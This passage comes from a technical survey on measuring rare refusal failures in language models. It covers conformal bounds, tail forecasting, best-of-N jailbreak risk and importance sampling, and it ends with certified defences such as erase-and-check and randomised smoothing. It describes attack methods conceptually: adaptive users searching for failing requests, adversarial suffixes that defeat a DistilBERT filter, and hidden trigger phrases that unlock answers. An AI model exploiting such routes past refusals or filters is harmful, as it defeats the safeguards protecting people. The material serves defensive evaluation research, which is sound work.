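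A weaker guarantee is that the bound fails for at most a share α of the requests in any group that makes up at least a share δ of the traffic. A crude way to achieve this is to let the bound fail for at most a share αδ of all requests. Even if every failure falls in one group of size δ, at most a share α of that group is affected. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better without assumptions. To keep failures to 1% in every group that makes up at least 0.1% of traffic, a developer could allow at most one failure per 100,000 requests overall. That takes at least 99,999 calibration requests, and with exactly that many, the margin is the largest error among them.

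### Assumptions that would restore a guarantee

The impossibility comes from requiring coverage in every conceivable group. If the developer names groups beforehand, such as biology, cybersecurity and fraud, the evaluator can calibrate separately in each. With 999 calibration requests per group, the earlier 99% guarantee holds within each named group but does not extend to its subgroups.

For collections of groups that fall between a few named groups and all possible groups, Barber and colleagues measure richness by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. If each group consists of all points within some distance of a centre, the VC dimension in a space of d dimensions is d + 1. The guarantee is useful only if the VC dimension is well below δn/(ln n)², and a slightly stronger form of the guarantee cannot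 be achieved once the VC dimension is 2n + 2 or more.

These conditions are hard to meet for language models. Suppose a developer defines similar requests as ones with nearby activations in a model of width 4,096. The VC dimension is then 4,097, so 999 labelled requests are too few for anything beyond the crude method. For groups that make up 1% of traffic, meeting the condition for a useful guarantee would take well over 100 million calibration requests, although this figure is rough because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified. Using fewer dimensions would help if they still separated the requests the model refuses from those it answers.

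Another option is to assume that r(x) changes smoothly, so that similar requests have similar refusal probabilities. If the refusal probabilities of two requests at distance d differ by at most K × d, then any request at distance d from a tested request with r = 0.99 has a refusal probability of at least 0.99 − K × d. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) uses this local approach to make an estimate at one target point chosen in advance, combining labelled data, unlabelled inputs and machine predictions. In experiments, its intervals came close to the intended coverage.

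K is hard to justify for refusals. In examples from Reuter and Schulze and from Desyatirikov, two requests that differ by only one name or a few spaces can have very different refusal probabilities. Distances between activations may work better than distances between words, but testing a sample of pairs cannot rule out exceptions.

The remaining option is to examine the new request itself. The two imaginary models behave alike on all other requests, but anyone with the weights can compute what each would do with x. *BEAVER* (2025) does this by exploring a tree of possible responses and tracking how much probability it has classified. At every step, this gives guaranteed upper and lower limits on the chance that the model violates a given property, with no sampling error. In tests on five open-weight models and three safety tasks, it certified more requests as risky than a sampling-based method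 did, using less computation. The evaluator has to repeat the computation for each new request. *BEAVER* also uses these results to certify a whole distribution of requests, where the only remaining uncertainty comes from which requests the evaluator drew.

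## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the sample

After 3,000 responses without a failure, a developer can bound the average failure probability at about 0.1%, but the service may later receive millions of requests. A bound tight enough for that scale would require millions of test responses. A forecast needs far fewer because it assumes that the pattern among the riskiest requests in a small test continues among rarer ones. If that assumption is wrong, the forecast can fail without warning, unlike the guarantees for requests from the same source as the test.

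### A straight line through the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by Anthropic staff, use the fact that some requests come closer to failure than others even when every sampled response is a refusal. They take the elicitation probability p of each tested request and convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small values of p. A probability of 0.000001 has a score of −2.63, 0.0001 has −2.22, and 0.5 has 0.37.

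The next step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that for these scores it is the Gumbel family, in which the chance of exceeding a score ψ is

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β))

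where μ and β are constants. For high scores the inner exponential is tiny, and since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small, taking logarithms gives approximately

ln S(ψ) = −ψ/β + μ/β

This is a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with negative slope a. It describes the upper tail of the individual scores as well as their maximum. The evaluator fits it by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 requests, the highest score marks the 1-in-1,000 level and the tenth highest marks the 1-in-100 level.

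To forecast further out, write ψₙ for the score that one request in n exceeds. By definition S(ψₙ) = 1/n, so

ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b

−ln n = aψₙ + b

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

The paper prints the last line with ln n − b, which appears to be a slip. Converting the score back into a probability gives

−ln pₙ = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, −ln pₙ shrinks as a power of n, and pₙ itself rises towards 1.

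Suppose the 1-in-100 request has an elicitation probability of 0.000001 and the 1-in-1,000 request has 0.0001. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

| Rarity of the request | −ln p | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
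| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

Every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. The sign as printed would make the 1-in-10,000 forecast 0.99, which cannot be right for a line through these points. An evaluator who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no failures, but the line predicts that one request in 100,000 fails about once in 60 attempts.

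The case for the Gumbel family is an analogy. A language model's loss falls as a power of the computing used to train it, and Jones and colleagues suggest that searching more requests for the riskiest one resembles further optimisation. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but does not prove it. The line will eventually overestimate the risk if the scores have an upper limit, as in one of the other two families, and will underestimate it if the tail is heavier, as in the third. Ten points are too few to distinguish the three families with much confidence.

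Ten values are also too few to estimate the slope precisely. Even if the tail follows a straight line exactly, the estimated slope is uncertain by about a third (1/√10 ≈ 32%). In the example, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 is 0.017, but changing the rise in score per tenfold step by up to a third, with the 1-in-1,000 value held fixed, puts it anywhere from 0.005 to 0.04.

### From the riskiest request to the risk of a deployment

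Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast three quantities, including the highest elicitation probability among n new requests. Their forecast for this maximum is pₙ, the level that one request in n exceeds on average. This is a reasonable central guess, but the chance that all n requests stay below pₙ is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for large n. Even if pₙ were known exactly, the maximum would therefore be higher than forecast in about 63% of deployments.

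A cautious developer could extrapolate the line further. The chance that any of n requests exceeds the 1-in-20n level is about 5%, so for 100,000 requests the developer would use the 1-in-2-million level. In the example, this raises the figure from 0.017 to 0.09. The higher figure would be a 95% bound if the line were correct that far out, but the test cannot establish that it is.

Another is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The evaluator reads this off the line by finding the n at which pₙ equals the threshold. The last is the chance of at least one failure when n requests each receive one response:

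1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

If the line in the example held throughout the tail, the average elicitation probability would be about 1.3 in a million, and 100,000 requests would produce at least one failure about 12% of the time. More than 90% of that average comes from requests rarer than 1 in 1,000, so a test of 1,000 requests would usually contain none of the requests that contribute most to it.

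### How the forecasts performed

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests for each question, and discarded any that already contained the key word of the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, fitting the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and comparing its forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The rival method fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −ln p follows a log-normal distribution.

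The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. The method gives no way to tell beforehand which forecasts will be far off. More data reduced the average error to 1.2, with 1,000 test requests and 90,000 new ones. With 100 test requests and 10,000 new ones, the straight line did no better than the log-normal fit.

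The direction of the errors matters more for safety. The straight line underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. A valid 95% upper bound would be too low in at most 5% of cases, so even the better method's forecasts can't serve as such bounds. Since an exact pₙ would be too low 63% of the time, a rate of 34% also suggests that the line tends to overestimate. Jones and colleagues saw the same tendency when they used forecasts to choose between two models for writing test requests, and the overestimate grew as the forecasts extended further.

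Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. But a request that makes this sentence more likely may not make other harmful answers more likely. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 requests, sampling at least 100 responses to each and counting those that contained the key word. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest value in the test set. This is encouraging, but sampling can only measure fairly large probabilities, and forecasts of these have less room for error than forecasts of values near one in a billion. The counts may also include refusals, since a refusal can contain the key word.

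In another test, the developer's system instructions varied, and a failure meant choosing a power-seeking or similarly undesirable option in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.06, half that of the log-normal fit. The probabilities were also large in this test.

All these models date from 2024. For a model that reasons before it answers, a single pass no longer gives the probability of the answer. The study also gives no uncertainty estimates and extrapolates at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. It assumes that new requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, but adaptive users deliberately change their requests so that this is not true.

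### More attempts at the same questions

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead presents SABER, a method that predicts how many of a fixed set of harmful questions a user will get answered after many more attempts. Each attempt consists of rewriting the question, sampling a response and having a judge label it.

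If an attempt at one question succeeds with probability θ, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Since θ varies between questions, SABER assumes that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this distribution gives, for large N, the share of questions still unanswered:

U(N) ≈ C × N^(−α)

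where C depends on α and β. The constant cancels when the evaluator divides the value at N by the value already measured at a smaller number of attempts, n:

U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 60% of questions have been answered at least once within 100 attempts, and the pattern of successes gives α = 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, the unanswered share should fall from 40% to 40% × 0.1^0.4 ≈ 16%, leaving about 84% answered. The baseline in the study treats each question's observed success rate as exact. It therefore assumes that a question with no success in 100 attempts will never be answered, and its prediction stays at about 60%.

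Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with three automated ways of rewriting questions, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per question to predict the percentage of questions answered within 1,000 attempts. Its mean error was 1.66 percentage points and its largest error was about 6 points, while the baseline's mean error was 12.04 points.

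These failures were not rare, however. In all twelve combinations, the models had answered at least 72% of the questions by the thousandth attempt, and in several they had answered nearly all of them, which leaves little to predict. The beta distribution also gives every question some chance of success, so SABER would wrongly predict an eventual answer even to a question that a filter always blocks. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe only the chosen questions and the chosen pipeline.

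Repeating a request does not change its failure probability, but each attempt is another chance for it to fail. Sending new requests raises the risk in a different way, because some of them will have higher failure probabilities. The invented line from the earlier example shows how much this difference matters when a user can collect 100,000 responses.

| Use of 100,000 responses | Chance of at least one failure |
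|---|---|
| 100,000 different requests, once each | about 12% |
| The 1-in-100 request every time | 9.5% |
| The 1-in-1,000 request every time | over 99.99% |

The last option works only for someone who knows which request to repeat. Someone with access to log-probabilities could identify that request by running each of the 1,000 requests through the model once.

### Measuring one very small probability

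A forecast of either kind needs measurements to start from, and for refusals these may be too small for plain sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise the fixed sentences of Jones and colleagues as a stand-in for harm and estimate the probability of any harmful response instead. They use importance sampling, which draws responses from a second model q that fails more often, then corrects for the difference:

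p(x) = E_q[ P(y | x) / q(y | x) × h(y) ]

Here P is the original model, h(y) is 1 if a judge calls response y harmful and 0 otherwise, and the average is over responses from q. Suppose the original model gives one harmful answer with probability 0.00002 and the unsafe model gives it with probability 0.2. Each appearance is weighted by 0.00002 / 0.2 = 0.0001. In 500 samples from the unsafe model, the answer appears about 100 times, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 500 = 0.00002, which matches its probability under the original model. Sampling from the original model would take tens of thousands of responses to produce this answer once.

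Angell and colleagues made the unsafe model by altering the original's activations, so the method requires access to the weights. On 313 plainly harmful requests and five open models, it matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always took the most likely token, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples at temperature 1. The 74% figure depends heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 would report at least one failure for 63% of requests even if the model always refused.

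Innocent rewording greatly changed the probabilities. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the worst of 25 paraphrases raised the estimate from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. Angell and colleagues used the estimates for 30% of all the paraphrases to predict the highest probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The test is weaker than it appears because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both groups, and the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first.

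Importance sampling can also give very inaccurate estimates when the unsafe model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original gives harmful answer A once in a million samples and harmful answer B once in 100,000, while the unsafe model gives A half the time and B no more often than the original does. The estimate is correct when averaged over many runs, but 99% of runs of 1,000 samples will miss B and put the rate of harmful answers at one in a million, which is 11 times too low. In the other 1% of runs, B appears with a large weight and the estimate is far too high.

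Two later methods try to direct sampling toward the rare event. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust the weights of the second model until the event becomes common, with a penalty when a few samples begin to dominate the estimate. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used for training. The tests used GPT-2, a small, old model, and events such as the presence of particular tokens, which are easier to verify than harm. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without using a second one, and periodically shift sampling to the partial responses that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

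### Interpolating between a safe and an unsafe model

Another method from 2026 uses the whole range between a model and a version of it without refusals. At each token, it mixes the logits of the two:

z_w = w × z_original + (1 − w) × z_unsafe

The mixture is the unsafe model at w = 0 and the original model at w = 1. The evaluator samples at several values of w where harmful answers are common enough to count. In the tests, once the mixture's compliance rate was below 50%, the logarithm of that rate fell roughly in a straight line as w rose. If the mixture complies 10% of the time at w = 0.4 and 1% at w = 0.6, extending the line gives 0.01% at w = 1.

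The method's developers claim that it needs up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They tested it on HarmBench requests that Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, had refused 100 times out of 100. They used AUROC to measure how well the method separated requests that the model answered at least once in 100,000 samples from those it never answered. AUROC depends only on how the requests are ranked, so the 30-fold saving doesn't show how accurate the probability estimates are. A method could rank every request correctly and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about each probability.

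The interpolation method also beat importance sampling, but in that comparison the importance samples came directly from the unsafe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found to reduce errors. Nobody has a theoretical reason why the line should be straight, and it may bend in other models. The evaluator needs the logits of both versions, so only developers and people with the weights can use the method. It also shares a weakness with importance sampling. In the example with two harmful answers, mixing in the unsafe model makes A more common but doesn't change the probability of B, so extending the line estimates the probability of A alone.

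However, the check at each value of w can be any pass-or-fail test, including an entire automated search for harmful answers over several turns. That would make it possible to forecast the failure rate on an evaluation that the original model always passes.

### Estimates that do not rely on finding an example

All of these methods require observed failures, either in the original model or in a less safe one. At the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, Wu and Hilton (2025) studied whether an estimator could work without them in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their experiments used very small models with one, two or four layers.

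Wu and Hilton used a deliberately simple setting, in which a program drew random inputs from one of eight specified distributions, such as strings of Spanish tokens. The rare event was that a particular token was the model's most likely next token. They found the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs and kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then estimated these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of the events to appear even once in plain sampling.

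They tried two versions of importance sampling, which this time searched for inputs that made the token likely. They also tried activation extrapolation. Its main version records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each one into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the event requires an unusual value in both parts, and each such value occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the method can estimate a probability of one in 100 million even if no real sample contains both.

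Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This error measure is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, so it penalizes underestimating the risk more than overestimating it. Both kinds of importance sampling scored better on it than activation extrapolation, and the main version of activation extrapolation scored better than guessing the same constant for every token.

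Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling cannot work when nobody can find a failing input. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed so that no one can find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would give an estimate of zero for the probability of any particular output. Anyone who treats the function as random can give the right answer, 1 in 2²⁵⁶, without finding such an input. A model that drops its refusals only when a request contains a long secret password would pose a similar problem.

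The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues more broadly that estimates of this kind could detect more types of catastrophic behaviour than methods that depend on finding an input that triggers it. Developers might also train a model directly to lower its estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do and which may not prevent failures on inputs they haven't found.

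This is a reason to want such estimators, but there is little evidence so far that they work. Wu and Hilton studied only single tokens, at temperature 0, on inputs whose tokens were independent. None of these conditions holds for refusals. The method also assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), this assumption is often false for language models, and it mostly leads to overestimates for rare events.

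The same paper instead uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 10% of requests pass a first level of severity, 10% of those pass a second, and 30% of those pass a third, the probability of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. At each level the evaluator generates new requests near the ones that passed, so no step involves a small probability.

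*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of this type with text-only access. It measures how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, with as few as 200 requests per estimate. The test of long responses included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Response length provides a natural series of levels, which the text of a flat refusal lacks.

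Eshra and colleagues used a separate model to turn random numbers into the tokens of each request, so that the probabilities would be well defined. The results varied substantially with the choice of that model, and the researchers describe the results as reference measures for comparing systems, not as estimates of how often real users would see the behaviour.

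## When the unsampled requests are different or chosen to fail

A clean test on random requests bounds the failures on further requests from the same source. But the source of a deployed model's requests rarely stays the same for long. A new feature attracts new customers, a news story changes what people ask about, and some users deliberately look for requests that fail. The earlier bounds still hold in a weaker form if the traffic changes modestly, but not if someone is determined to find failures.

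### When the mix of requests changes

Write P_test(x) for the chance of drawing request x in the test and P_new(x) for its chance after deployment. If no request becomes more than B times as likely, the average failure probability grows by at most a factor of B:

F_new = Σ P_new(x) × (1 − r(x)) ≤ B × Σ P_test(x) × (1 − r(x)) = B × F_test

A bound of 0.1% becomes 5% at B = 50. At B = 1,000 it becomes 100%, which rules nothing out.

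The worst case can happen. Suppose 1% of the harmful requests in the test concern cybersecurity, and the model fails on 10% of those and on nothing else, so F_test is 0.1%. The developer then launches a product for programmers, and cybersecurity grows to half of all harmful requests. Each such request is now 50 times as likely, so the average failure probability also rises 50-fold, to 5%.

Sometimes a developer knows only that a limited part of the traffic has changed. The total variation distance δ measures this. It is the largest difference between the chances that the two sources give to any set of requests, and

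F_new ≤ F_test + δ

With δ = 0.2, the 0.1% bound becomes 20.1%, because the changed fifth of the traffic might fail every time. This bound still works when the old source could never have produced some of the new requests, for instance because every test request was in English and some users write in Welsh. The factor-of-B bound does not exist in that case, because those requests had zero probability under the old source, and zero multiplied by any B is still zero.

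Neither B nor δ is easy to measure. Long requests seldom recur, so two logs have almost no requests in common, whether or not they come from the same source. A developer can compare the shares of broad subjects and reweight the old results to match. But in the example, only about 30 of the 3,000 tested requests would concern cybersecurity, and even if the model refused all 30, its failure rate on that subject could still be 9.5%.

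Tail forecasts depend on the same assumption. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test requests from past usage or a small trial release, but note that this does not handle changes over time. They also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which would let the developer revise the forecast as requests change.

### A failure that random tests miss

Suppose a model refuses every harmful request except those that contain a certain rare phrase, and always answers those. If the test source produces the phrase once in a million requests, the chance that 3,000 random tests all end in refusals is

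(1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.7%

All 3,000 results are refusals, so an estimator that predicts r̂(x) = 1 for every request fits them perfectly, and the data give no reason to make an exception for the phrase. The bound on the average is still correct, because it only puts F below 0.1% and F is one in a million, but someone who knows the phrase gets an answer every time.

About 3 million random tests would have a 95% chance of including this phrase at least once, but a longer phrase could be arbitrarily rarer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible requests of 100 tokens. Most are nonsense, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain, and a trillion tests would cover 10⁻⁸⁸ of them. An estimator can bound r(x) for the untested requests only with an assumption that connects them to the tested ones.

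### What an adaptive user changes

The average of r(x) describes random traffic, but an adaptive user looks for requests where r(x) is lowest. Suppose 0.1% of harmful requests fail every time. A user who tries 1,000 different harmful requests has a 63% chance of finding at least one that always fails, and can then send it repeatedly. The user's request distribution now puts all its probability on a single request, so B is enormous and the earlier bound is useless.

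If the developer uses an estimator to decide which requests can skip a stronger filter, the best requests for the user have a high r̂(x) and a low r(x), so the user is searching for the estimator's largest errors. Conformal guarantees do not hold for requests chosen this way, because they require the new request to be one more random draw. This is true even when the user has no insight into the estimator. If a user draws 1,000 candidates from the original source and keeps the one with the largest error, that error will exceed every error in a calibration set of 999 about half the time (1,000 chances in 1,999).

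Evaluators can also search for failures, as developers commonly do. Finding a failure proves that r(x) is low for that request, but finding none proves much less. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser may explore the wrong kind of change or get stuck before it reaches the worst request. They add that it may also find failures too rare to occur in practice. Searching therefore gives an upper limit on the lowest refusal probability, but a guarantee of safety needs a lower limit.

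### The double effect of exposure

Anyone with access to log-probabilities can measure r(x) with less computation. An evaluator interested in a known piece of text can replace around 100,000 sampled responses with one pass through the model, and an adaptive user can do the same at every step of a search.

Log-probabilities help the user more than the evaluator, though. The user needs only one request with a low r(x) and can use log-probabilities to tell whether each attempt is getting closer to it. The evaluator wants to know about all requests, and nearly all of them remain unmeasured even when each is easy to measure. Exposing log-probabilities to the public helps outside evaluators and users who search for failures, but it adds nothing to the developer's own measurements, because the developer can read them internally whatever the public API returns.

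An accurate estimator has a similar double effect. If users can send it requests, or train a copy from the model's responses, they can use it to find which changes of wording lower r(x) without sampling the model. A developer has good reason to keep such an estimator private, but then outsiders can't check its accuracy.

### How detectors perform on new kinds of request

There are few direct tests of refusal estimators on unfamiliar requests, but classifiers that detect harmful requests face a similar problem. Lee and colleagues compared LADE with three guard models, which are classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples. They tested the detectors on plain harmful requests and on requests from five published attack methods. The table shows the share of these requests that each detector recognised.

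| Detector | Plain requests (AdvBench) | Attack method it recognised most | Attack method it recognised least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 48.1% | 72.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 93.1% | 91.7% | 29.7% |
| WildGuard-7B | 99.8% | 100% | 55.3% |
| LADE | 96.2% | 100% | 78.0% |

WildGuard's average accuracy over ten collections of harmful and harmless requests was 94.7%, and the 55.3% would have been hard to predict from that average. Some of the misses may be correct decisions, since an attack method can change a request so much that it no longer asks for anything harmful. But these methods targeted the chat models, not the detectors, so the table does not show how well the detectors would work against a user who tried to evade them.

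Cunningham and colleagues trained their lower-compute classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic examples and tested them on about 6,500 harmful requests that included unfamiliar disguises and submissions from human testers. The classifiers generalised fairly well. Those made by retraining only the last layers of a large model had a clearly higher loss on familiar data than fully trained models that did equally well on the new requests, so a developer who compared them only on familiar data would have underrated them. One kind of probe averages over the whole request, which can hide a short dangerous passage in a long one. It did worse than the smallest separate classifier. The human testers had attacked other systems and knew nothing of these classifiers, so the results are evidence about unfamiliar requests and not about users who adapt to the classifiers.

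The clearest contrast between random and chosen requests comes from Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. They trained a small classifier, based on DistilBERT, to recognise harmful requests. It recognised all 120 in a held-out set, which gives a 95% upper bound of 2.5% on its miss rate for that source. They then used access to the classifier's internals to choose tokens to add to each request, and 12 were enough to reduce its detection rate to zero. The two results are consistent because the bound covers only requests drawn at random from that source.

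### Limiting how fast refusal can change

A worst-case bound requires an assumption that relates untested requests to tested ones, such as the earlier assumption that similar requests have similar refusal probabilities. Suppose replacing one token changes r(x) by at most 0.01. If a tested request has r(x) = 0.999, then every request made by replacing up to five of its tokens has r(x) of at least 0.949. For a 100-token request, there are about 7.5 × 10³² such requests.

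This is a lot for one test to cover, but covering all 10⁵⁰⁰ requests would still take more than 10⁴⁶⁷ tests. The assumption also fails for the DistilBERT classifier, which recognised every request before 12 tokens were added and none afterwards. Where possible, certified defences avoid the assumption by changing the system so that certain edits provably cannot lower the chance of refusal below a known value.

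### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues propose a defence called erase-and-check, which can be used against text added at the end of a request.

1. It passes the whole request to a safety filter.
2. It erases the last token and passes the shorter version to the filter, then erases another, until it has erased d tokens.
3. It blocks the request if the filter flags any version.

If someone adds at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful request. The filter therefore has at least the same chance to flag it as before. Write i(x) for the chance that the filter flags x by itself, and x + a for the request with the text a added. If the system refuses whatever it flags, then

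r(x + a) ≥ i(x) for every a of at most d tokens

This is a worst-case bound on requests that nobody has tested. At d = 20 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it covers 10¹⁰⁰ versions of each request, including those from attack methods that do not exist yet. It holds even if the user has log-probabilities or the filter's weights.

Kumar and colleagues extend the method to two wider classes of edit by erasing tokens from other parts of the request. The guarantee is the same, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. The table gives that number for a received request of 40 tokens when the program may erase up to 20.

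| Edit covered | What the program erases | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| Text added at the end | Tokens from the end | 21 |
| One block of text inserted anywhere | Every possible block | 611 |
| Separate tokens inserted anywhere | Every possible set of tokens | About 620 billion |

With the DistilBERT filter, checking all blocks of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per request. Erasing six tokens scattered anywhere in the request took 28 seconds.

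The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which was 92% for a filter made from Llama 2 on 520 requests from the collection AdvBench, and 100% for DistilBERT on the 120 held-out ones. The certificate covers every permitted addition to a request that the filter recognises, but the claim that the filter recognises new requests is statistical and rests on the 120 tests and the bound of 2.5%. A user can also exploit the remaining misses. If a filter missed a particular request at random 8% of the time, the guarantee would allow a 95% chance of at least one miss in 36 attempts.

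False alarms become more likely as the program checks more versions of a request. "How do I kill my neighbour's weeds?" is harmless, but erasing the end leaves "How do I kill my neighbour". In the tests with up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the two filters passed 97% and 98% of harmless requests. ChatGPT had written those requests on subjects such as supply and demand, so the results are weak evidence of how the filters would treat harmless questions that sound dangerous.

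The guarantee covers only insertions. It does not apply if the user rewords the harmful request, translates it, replaces a few of its words or spreads it over several messages, unless the filter independently recognises the new version. An adaptive user would next try changing the harmful request itself, and Kumar and colleagues list certificates for such changes as future work.

A faster variant checks a random 30% of the shortened versions. In tests it detected more than 90% of the altered requests, but it has no certificate. It had only a 30% chance of checking the original request, so the filter must also have recognised many versions with a little too much or too little erased. The attack targeted only the filter, and one aimed at the whole procedure might do better.

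### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing began as a defence for image classifiers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the majority result. A small change to the image hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the usual noise does not suit language models because text has no direct equivalent of slightly brighter pixels.

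SmoothLLM, an early version for text, changes random characters in N copies of a request and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states its certificate for a harmful request with attacking text added at the end. Let q be the chance that one altered copy draws no harmful answer. The chance that the defence holds is

Σ C(N, t) × qᵗ × (1 − q)^(N − t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

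where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and q = 0.8, the defence holds 99.4% of the time. With q = 0.4 it holds only 37% of the time, so a majority vote makes a weak defence slightly weaker.

To calculate q, the certificate assumes that the added text is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once at least k of the text's characters change. Then q depends only on how often the random changes hit k or more of those characters. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. In tests of two published attack methods, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes.

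An ε of 0.2 can raise the failure bound more than 200-fold. Suppose the random changes hit at least k characters in 90% of copies. Under the original assumption, q is at least 0.9, and ten copies fail to stop the attack at most about 0.015% of the time. If ε is 0.2, the guaranteed q falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the failure bound rises to 3.4%.

The newer certificate is less overstated, but its ε has to come from measurements of known attacks. A user who knows about the defence can look for added text that still works after many characters change, and the measured ε would not apply to it. The certificate is therefore also unreliable when the source of requests changes. Erase-and-check does not assume that new attacks resemble the measured ones.

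Another approach deletes tokens at random instead of changing characters. The 2026 framework builds its certificate on a stratified form of this, called randomised ablation. The basic argument is short. Suppose a request has 100 tokens, the program keeps ten at random in each copy, and the user has replaced three. The chance that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens is

(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 72.7%

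Copies that keep none of the replaced words are the same as they would have been without the replacements, so the user can influence at most 27.3% of the votes. If the classifier would have flagged more than 77.3% of the copies of the original request, a majority is certain to still vote for refusal. This certificate covers replaced words, which erase-and-check does not. However, the classifier must recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its tokens, and few requests are repetitive enough for that. Keeping more tokens makes this easier but reduces the number of replacements that the certificate can cover.

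*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general and a new defence that needs only text access to the model. The paper also reports that the defence works against adaptive attacks. This is useful evidence, but it is weaker than a certificate for every edit of a given size because it covers only the attacks tested.

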